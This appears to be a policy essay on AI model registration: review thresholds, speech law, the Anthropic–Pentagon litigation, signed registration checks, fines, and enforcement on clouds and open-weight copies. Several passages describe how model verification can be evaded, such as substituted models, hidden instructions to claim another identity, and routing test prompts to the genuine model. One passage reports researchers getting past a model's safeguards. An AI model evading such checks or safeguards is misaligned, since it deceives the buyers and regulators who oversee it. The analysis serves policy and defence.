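If each day of delay costs the developer and the public $2 million, the 783 days of delay a year cost about $1.6 billion. The review catches 1.4 defective models a year, so it pays for itself if stopping each one prevents at least $1.1 billion of harm. That threshold falls to about $350 million if the review runs while the developer is still preparing the launch and adds no delay. For a very successful model, a day of delay might cost $20 million, and both thresholds would be ten times higher.

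These sums leave out an important benefit, which is that developers who expect a review may fix defects before they file. The agency will never see those defects. The sums also leave out the harm of delay, since a sound model held for three months can't help anyone find software flaws or diagnose patients during that time.

A quick second look could correct many mistaken holds. If a separate team re-examines the 4.1 held models, keeps 90% of the defective ones on hold and clears 80% of the sound ones, only 1.8 stay on hold, and 70% of those are defective. The defective share of releases rises from 3.8% to 4.1%. These figures assume the second team doesn't repeat the first team's errors, which is a good reason to give it different tests.

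Nobody knows what share of models are defective, and Carpenter and Ezell think people can't yet estimate probabilities of this sort. An agency also never learns whether a model it refused would have done harm. It can still estimate its detection rate by secretly adding models with planted flaws to the review queue, and its false-alarm rate by tracking what happens to models it held and later released.

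### When a licence restrains speech

A rule that makes people get permission before they speak is a prior restraint. American courts presume that stopping speech in advance is unconstitutional, though the government may sometimes punish harmful speech afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government said publication would harm national security.

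Drugs and aircraft aren't speech, so the FDA and FAA don't face this problem when they approve them. AI models are harder to classify.

The best precedent for treating a model's parameters as speech concerns encryption. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, but the government required him to get an export licence. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the code was speech, because programmers use it to share ideas, and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before any rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court agreed that source code has constitutional protection.

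Unlike source code, parameters are not written by people, and hardly anyone can read them. A file of a trillion numbers serves more to run a model than to express ideas. But researchers study published parameters to learn how models work, and a ban on publication would limit that exchange of knowledge.

Outputs look more like speech because they are usually words. A developer can argue that it shapes its model's outputs much as an editor shapes a newspaper, and users have an interest in receiving information regardless of its source. But the developer doesn't know or choose most of the sentences its model produces. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

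If courts apply speech law to registration, the procedure has to change a great deal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required three safeguards. The censor must either license the film or go to court within a short, fixed time. Any restraint before a judge rules must be brief, and the judge must rule promptly. The censor must prove that the film is unprotected.

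The last requirement would undermine the core of the stronger version of registration by moving the burden of proof from the developer to the government.

A legislature can reduce this risk by basing refusals on what a model can do rather than on the content it produces. "The model can break into computer networks" is a much safer ground for refusal than "the model spreads dangerous ideas". In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a permit scheme that ignores the content of speech, such as the one for events in Chicago's parks, doesn't need all the *Freedman* safeguards. Such a scheme still needs clear standards that a court can check, so a law that let officials refuse any model they considered "unsafe" would be vulnerable to challenge. China's 31 content risks would almost certainly fail as a basis for licensing in the United States.

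Extreme danger may sometimes justify a restraint even on plain speech. In 1979 a federal judge accepted the government's argument about danger and stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. But the order couldn't keep the information secret, and the government dropped the case about six months later, after others had published similar information.

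The law should also treat publishing a model's parameters differently from selling access to it. Publication is closer to speech, so it needs the fuller court procedure, even though nobody can undo it. A paid service that carries out tasks looks much more like an ordinary product.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, shows how a developer can challenge an official who has power over its business. The dispute concerned government purchasing, and Anthropic could sell Claude to the public throughout. An official who refused to register a model, however, would stop nearly all its sales.

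Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses by 27 February. If it refused, he would either label the company a risk to the military's supply chain or force it to provide Claude under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

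The department then issued two formal designations under separate laws. One was dated 3 March, but Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that the company didn't receive it until 19 March. Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other in Washington, and the two courts reached opposite results.

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) went almost entirely in Anthropic's favour. Judge Rita Lin found on 27 August that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. Because she found retaliation, she didn't need to rely on the rule against prior restraint.

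Several of her other findings apply directly to the review of AI models. The department's whole rationale was a four-page memo written after Hegseth had announced the result. The department mainly feared that Anthropic could switch Claude off or alter it during a battle. But the company can't reach its models once they run on military systems, and could have explained this if asked. A draft decision sent for comment, like the one Calder received on 7 May, is meant to catch such mistakes.

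The official who wrote the memo was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The day after the department finalised the designation, he emailed the company to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal. An official who is negotiating with a developer over something else should not make decisions about its registration.

The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. An official who refuses to register one company's model because nobody understands it will have the same difficulty justifying the refusal if rivals' models are no better understood and already on sale. The regulator needs to apply a single published standard to every model.

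In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority found ample support for the department's concern. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and the two sides had disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. The majority held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and that notice and a chance to respond after the decision were fair enough.

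The wording of the laws explains part of the difference. The statute in the California case covers sabotage by "an adversary", and Judge Lin thought a company that argues openly over a contract didn't fit. The statute in the Washington case covers "any person" who might manipulate a system, and it lets the department delay notice in an urgent case. Both laws require officials to determine that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. Judge Lin found that officials had only used standard phrases to say so, with no sign that anyone had considered the alternatives. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at a hearing in Washington, Anthropic's lawyer pointed out that the government could simply not buy the model.

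Anthropic's victory in California left the designation under the other law in force. A week later, a senior Pentagon official said the company was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). In October the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

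### Should an agency or a court decide?

The dispute supports both sides of the argument over who should have the power to refuse. A judge exposed weak reasons that the department might otherwise never have had to defend. But the final judgment in California came almost six months after the designation, and the ruling in Washington nearly seven. If a court had to decide every refusal from the beginning, as Anthropic's draft bill provides, a dangerous model could be on sale for much of that time unless the judge issued a temporary order.

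Temporary orders can come quickly but are unpredictable. The California court blocked the government's actions on 26 March, about three weeks after the designation. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the other designation. MeriTalk quotes the court as weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against military needs during a war. A court asked to pause the refusal of Heron 2 might reason the same way, and Calder would then lose months of sales even if it eventually won.

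An agency has the staff to test a model, and it can act when evidence is missing, which is hard for a judge who expects the government to prove danger. A judge is more independent and harder for a president to pressure, but has to rely on experts hired by each side and may never have seen a model tested.

For ordinary commercial releases, it is probably better for the agency to decide first and a court to review the decision quickly. The law could send every challenge to one named court, to avoid another pair of conflicting rulings, and require a judgment within 30 days. The model would stay off the market until then, because the court can let Calder start selling later but can't undo the harm from a bad release.

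The judge would check that the agency followed its published standard, answered Calder's reply and considered narrower conditions. The judge would give weight to the agency's findings on technical questions, but not on whether an official was punishing the company.

Publishing a model's parameters needs a different rule in case courts treat it as speech. The agency could order a short hold, perhaps ten days, and would then have to go to court itself and prove the danger. That would make an open-weight release harder for the government to stop than a paid service, even though the open-weight release is more dangerous if the agency is right about the model. If the Constitution requires this stricter procedure, a legislature can't remove the problem by ordinary statute, but it can give the agency more time to prepare by requiring developers to file well before they publish.

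## Enforcing registration on developers, buyers and copies of a model

If a regulator refuses to register Heron 2 for laboratory work, thousands of laboratories have to comply, and no agency could visit them all. Hadfield and McKernon and colleagues would therefore have business customers do much of the enforcement, by requiring them to check that a model is registered and penalizing them if they don't. This works well against a company that sells access to its model, but much less well against copies that are already public, foreign sellers with nothing to lose, and developers that use their own models.

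### Making buyers check

Requiring buyers to check that a model is registered has precedents. US employers have to confirm that the people they hire may work in the country, and pharmacies have to confirm that a licensed practitioner wrote a prescription for a controlled drug. In both cases a private business does the checking, so the government needs fewer inspectors. A developer with an unregistered model would also start losing sales before any prosecution.

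McKernon and colleagues would scale the fines to how much a buyer uses the model and, for large organisations, to turnover. The duty could begin 6 to 12 months after the register opens, to give businesses time to learn about it. They expect the duty to work best between businesses, because prosecuting every member of the public who uses a chatbot would probably waste public money. A phone maker or search engine company that risked a large fine would demand that the developer guarantee by contract that its model is registered or doesn't need to be.

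Such a guarantee matters because a buyer usually can't tell whether a model is above the threshold. The register could issue signed exemptions for models below it, and a buyer that relied on a false guarantee in good faith should pay nothing.

Many buyers never deal with the developer. A hospital might buy record-keeping software from a company that gets its AI from a second company, which sends the requests to Heron 2. The simplest rule would require the company that calls the model to check the registration and pass the result down the chain. The hospital would then only need a list of the models its software uses.

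### How the off-switch would work

Hadfield suggests that buyers might check a model's status at every call, meaning every request their software sends to it. McKernon and colleagues compare the check to the certificates behind the padlock in a web browser. Neither gives a full technical design, but one could work like this for Heron 2:

1. **Issue.** The register creates a short record with the model's name, digital fingerprint, permitted uses and expiry time. It signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the register made the record and that nobody has altered it.
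2. **Delivery.** Calder's servers collect a fresh record every hour and send it to customers along with the model's answers.
3. **Check.** The customer's software confirms the signature, the expiry time and the permitted use. If any of these is wrong, it stops sending requests.
4. **Suspension.** The register stops issuing records for Heron 2. Within an hour the last one expires, and every customer's check fails.

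How long each record lasts determines how quickly a suspension takes effect. If Heron 2 handles a million tasks a day, customers could run up to a million more after a suspension with records that last a day, but only about 42,000 with records that last an hour. Checking the register before every task would stop use almost immediately. But the register would then have to handle a million queries a day for this model alone, and its operator would learn how often each customer uses the model.

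If records expire every hour, a two-hour outage at the register would stop every registered model in the country. The law could let software accept an expired record for another 12 hours if the register is unreachable and hasn't published a suspension notice. The customer's software should check for that notice itself, since Calder would have a reason not to pass it on.

The switch also depends on customers' software responding to it. A business could remove the check, but it would be knowingly breaking the law, and an auditor could discover that the code was missing.

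### Checking which model is answering

Calder could send the record for Heron 2 while another model answers the requests. Similarly, an employer can confirm that a name and number belong to an authorised worker without knowing whether the person at the desk is that worker.

Companies that host other developers' models seem to commonly substitute a smaller or compressed model, which costs less to run. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that didn't statistically match those from the published parameters.

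A business that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can calculate the fingerprint of the files and compare it with the register. When someone else runs the model, the buyer sees only the text it produces. The buyer can ask the model its name, but this became much less reliable when Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, gave three models a hidden instruction to claim to be Llama. The researchers also trained programs to tell the output of full models from that of compressed versions, but the programs were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

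*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a newer test that does better by using the model's parameters. The tester sends 200 ordinary prompts to a service, then uses its own copy of the claimed model to calculate how likely that model was to give each answer. Honest services choose different settings, which tend to make all the answers somewhat more or less likely. The test corrects for this shift and counts the answers that still look very unlikely. If there are too many, another model probably wrote some of them.

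The test costs less than $0.16 in fees and takes two to eight minutes on one chip. Across 26 honest services, it raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. When a substitute wrote 10% of the answers, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It failed completely in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's platform. Doubling the number of prompts to 400 didn't help.

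That failure matters for registration because a developer would most likely substitute a close variant of the registered model, such as a version with a little extra training. The test would be much better at catching a reseller that substituted a cheap model from another company.

The test also requires the parameters, which buyers of a closed model don't have. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests resellers of models such as Claude and GPT without the parameters, by comparing their answers with a fingerprint taken from a reference service. If the developer is under suspicion, its own service can't be the reference. An inspector could instead buy 200 answers through an ordinary account and score them on Calder's premises, using the registered copy. The account and prompts have to look ordinary because a provider can recognise test questions and send only those to the right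 model, as Cai and colleagues point out.

Stronger evidence can come from the machine that runs the model. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area and sign a statement about what is inside. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design in which the secure hardware calculates the fingerprint of the model's parameters once at start-up. For each answer, the hardware then signs a record that links the model, its instructions, the input and the output. A customer's software could compare that fingerprint with the one in the register.

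Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that this only moves the trust to the chip maker, whose keys and software might have flaws, and that it ties the check to particular chips. He proposes a mathematical check instead, in which the provider publishes a code that commits it to one set of parameters and hidden instructions without revealing them. After answering, the provider produces a proof that randomly chosen parts of the calculation match the commitment.

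Anyone can check such a proof on an ordinary computer, and in one test this took about a hundredth of a second. Making the proof is much slower, taking 450 seconds on a graphics chip for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. An inspector who asked for proofs of 1,000 random answers a day would use 125 chip-hours on that model. Under the default settings, a provider could skip almost half the computation, or replace almost half the words, on every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth makes the proofs require about 6.6 times as much computation.

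For now, a regulator should probably require secure hardware where the chips support it and make undercover purchases elsewhere. Neither method would reveal whether Calder has quietly loosened a filter outside the sealed area, so inspectors would still need to examine the logs.

### How large a fine has to be

The 2025 U.S. Senate bill on AI risk evaluation sets a fine of at least $1 million for each day of a violation, or $365 million a year. Under the EU's AI Act, fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Which of these is harsher depends on the size of the company:

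| Yearly revenue | $1 million a day for a year | A fine of 3% of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 73% of revenue | $15 million |
| $5 billion | 7.3% of revenue | $150 million |
| $50 billion | 0.7% of revenue | $1.5 billion |

The last row roughly matches the scale of the leading AI companies in 2026. Anthropic spent about $109 million a day on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, so another $1 million a day would increase that spending by less than 1%. The two fines are equal at a revenue of about $12.2 billion. A law could impose whichever is higher, so that a company with little revenue would still face a substantial fine.

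McKernon and colleagues also prefer fines set as a share of turnover, with higher fines for repeated or serious violations. One of their precedents is the $2.3 billion, about 4.6% of its turnover, that Pfizer paid in 2009 for promoting drugs for uses outside their registration.

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in revenue releases a model 90 days before registering it and earns an extra $20 million a day in profit, or $1.8 billion in total. The daily fines would total $90 million, and the fine of 3% of revenue would be $1.5 billion. The developer would therefore profit from releasing early even if the regulator caught it every time.

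Now suppose that business customers make up 80% of those sales and refuse to use an unregistered model. The profit falls to $360 million, and the 3% fine deters the company if it expects at least a 24% chance of having to pay, but the daily fine still doesn't deter it. The buyers' duty therefore deters the company more than any plausible increase in the daily fine would, provided the buyers comply.

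Losing registration can cost a developer more than either fine. A suspension that costs $20 million a day would cost $1.5 billion in 75 days. But a regulator might hesitate to suspend a model that hospitals and power companies rely on, and a developer that expects this has less to fear. Fines let the regulator punish the developer without cutting off its customers.

The Senate bill has a gap for open-weight models. It defines deployment as an action that gives access to a model outside the developer's custody. A developer that published a model's parameters could argue that it had violated the ban on deployment only on the day of publication and owed $1 million, however long people went on using the copies. The developer might still owe more, because the separate duty to take part in federal testing would continue. It would be safer to set the fine for unlawful publication as a share of turnover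 from the start.

### Cloud companies and chip owners

If a developer and its customers both ignore the law, the regulator can turn to the companies that own the chips. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a review of the research, describes a proposal for cloud companies to keep records of large customers, verify the information those customers provide and cut off those that break the rules. It notes that this is easier for training than for running models, because training involves a few identifiable customers who rent chips for months. Companies that run models receive huge numbers of small requests, many from other software, and inspecting each one would invade users' privacy.

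Training Heron 2 took far more computing power than running a copy does. It took 4.5 × 10^25 operations, which would occupy 10,000 chips for about 130 days if each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A cloud company would almost certainly notice that. A copy's trillion parameters take up 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each, so they fit on 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, leaving 40 gigabytes for the computation.

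A sensible duty would therefore apply only above a fairly high level of use. A customer that rented more than 1,000 chips, for example, would have to state which registered model it was training or running. The cloud company would compare the model's fingerprint with the register, without needing to read anyone's conversations. It would keep the record for several years and cut off the service if the model was suspended from the register.

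The fingerprint check should compare each model against a list of permitted models instead of suspended ones, because changing a single parameter would stop a copy from matching a suspended model. If the cloud company had to ask about every large model that wasn't on the register, it would have to ask about the altered copy too.

This duty misses developers that own their data centres, as well as small groups running a stolen or published copy on a few machines. The 2025 Senate bill would have the Department of Energy propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud use continuously, but it wouldn't set up the monitoring. Chip makers could report large sales, so that inspectors would at least know where to look.

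Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify and control the use of models, and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. But the ratings concern whether the technology exists, and how well it would help enforce a law varies a lot. None of the 20 was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

### Copies that are already public

Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. If a country now required registration and refused to register this model, people could still run copies of it, because they don't need Moonshot's servers.

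The law could still keep Kimi out of most ordinary business. Cloud companies would stop offering it, app makers would replace it, and a bank's auditors would check for it. Websites in the country would have to remove its files. This would protect the public from a model that gives unreliable answers or leaks customers' data. It would do almost nothing to stop a criminal who has already downloaded the files, and some people would download them because of the ban.

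Refusing to register a public model therefore makes more sense for some dangers than for others. The register can still prevent most of the harm if the danger is that businesses will trust the model too much, but if the model helps people attack computer networks, the country has to focus on defending those networks. With a domestic developer, the regulator's best chance to act is before the model is published.

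Someone else also has to register a foreign open-weight model if its developer won't. The EU's chemicals regulation puts the duty to register imported chemicals on importers, and an AI law could put a similar duty on the first company to offer the model commercially. A company offering Moonshot's Kimi, for example, wouldn't know how Moonshot trained it, but could give the regulator the complete parameters. Testers would then have better access than many of them now get to closed models.

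People often adapt open-weight models, and each adapted copy has a new fingerprint. Whoever adapts a model could submit a short entry naming the original, so that a suspension would apply to the whole family, but a dishonest maker could hide the connection. *One Token Is Enough* investigates whether one-word answers to simple prompts can identify a model's family, which would help inspectors if the method still works when someone tries to evade it.

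### Foreign developers and releases abroad

Strict registration rules might persuade developers to release their models in other countries. Moving their offices abroad wouldn't exempt them, because anyone who sells to customers in the country must register. Hadfield describes registration as a practical condition of market access, which lets a country regulate foreign developers that it can't easily fine.

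A developer's incentive to register in a country depends on how much revenue it earns there. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue might earn 30% of it, or $15 billion, in one large country. A three-month delay there would cost it at most $3.75 billion, and much less if it kept selling its older models in the meantime. Staying out of the country would cost it $15 billion every year. A country that provides 1% of the developer's revenue accounts for only $500 million a year, so the developer might leave it out or release there last. Smaller countries would do better to accept a larger neighbour's registrations or set up a joint register.

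Denying market access has the least effect on developers that give their models away, because they lose little when a country excludes them. Yet their releases are the hardest to undo.

Some customers would also find a way around the block. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini where the official services aren't available. It found 17 of these resellers, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. Fifteen had operators with no transparent or verifiable identity, so a regulator would have trouble finding anyone to punish.

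Zhang and colleagues examined 24 model offerings from three of the resellers, and 11 failed a test of whether the model was the one advertised. The official version of Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly, while the resellers' versions answered about 37% correctly. Some people would therefore get around a block, and some of them would end up with a worse model than the one the regulator refused. This strengthens the case for penalising buyers that ought to know better, such as hospitals and universities, since they are easier to find than the resellers.

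Businesses may also consider switching to a foreign developer that faces lighter rules. The research firm Forrester argues in *Total Recall* that a US company would only be exchanging one risk for another, because a European or Chinese model comes with its own export controls and its own government's influence. A registration law would give businesses even less reason to switch, because the foreign model would need the same registration.

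### Use inside a company

When a developer uses an unregistered model for its own research, there is no buyer to check that the model is registered, and there may be no outside cloud company to check either. The 2025 Senate bill's ban on deployment wouldn't apply, because the model stays in the developer's custody.

The developer's own systems could run the same check as its customers'. Calder's software would refuse to load a model unless its fingerprint had a valid record for internal use, and would log every attempt. This would prevent honest mistakes, such as a team using a version that nobody had filed. But a company determined to break the law could remove the check, since it controls the software.

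Enforcement would then rest on surprise inspections, records of chip use and employees who report violations. These usually produce evidence after a violation, so the law can punish secret internal use more reliably than it can prevent it. Comparing chip records with filings should still expose the largest cases, such as an unreported four-month training run at Calder's data centre.

Registration is easier to enforce on other businesses that run open-weight models privately, because a fingerprint check costs them almost nothing and an ordinary audit can confirm that they ran it.

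### When customers lose a model overnight

The United States has already forced a leading model offline without a register. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the government ordered it to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign employees. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the order gave no specific details of the security concern.

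The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could reproduce the most serious result, a demonstration of how to exploit one flaw. These included its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but if it is right, the suspension removed very little danger. *Check Before Launch*, from the think tank Third Way, which favours mandatory testing, criticises the government for issuing the order without a systematic evaluation or a finding that Fable 5 was riskier than other models.

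The government restored access in stages, starting on 26 June, when it approved Mythos 5 for a group that Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) puts at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

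The episode shows that a suspension can work within hours when one company runs the model. It also shows the drawback of having to suspend access for everyone or no one. A register of approved organisations and uses could have allowed them to continue without the two-week interruption.

Forrester thinks businesses suffered little because the models were only three days old and few businesses had built anything on them. A suspension a year later could be much worse. For example, a hospital might use a model to draft reports on 400 scans a day, saving a doctor five minutes on each. Without it, the hospital would need another 33 hours of doctors' time a day, or about 600 hours over 18 days.

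Forrester recommends that businesses list every process that depends on a particular model, test a replacement in advance and build their software so that they can switch. A registration law could require hospitals, power companies and other essential services to do the same. Switching takes work because models behave differently, and the replacement may have the same fault as the original, so these services should also practise working without any model.

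The law could also match the scope of a suspension to the reason for it:

| Reason | Who has to stop | Who may continue for a time |
|---|---|---|
| The filing is incomplete but nobody has found a danger | New customers | Existing customers, for 30 days |
| Strangers can get past the safeguards | The public and unidentified customers | Identified customers with a narrow, monitored use |
| The model misbehaves without being asked | Everyone | Only users with a separate check that catches the fault |

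The register could put these limits in the signed record, so that customers' software applied them automatically. Attackers could exploit any exception, for example with a stolen hospital account, so exceptions should be narrow and expire quickly. The hospital's exception would also depend on the danger. The hospital could probably keep using a model that hackers had learned to misuse, but it would need to stop at once if the model had started inventing findings in scans.
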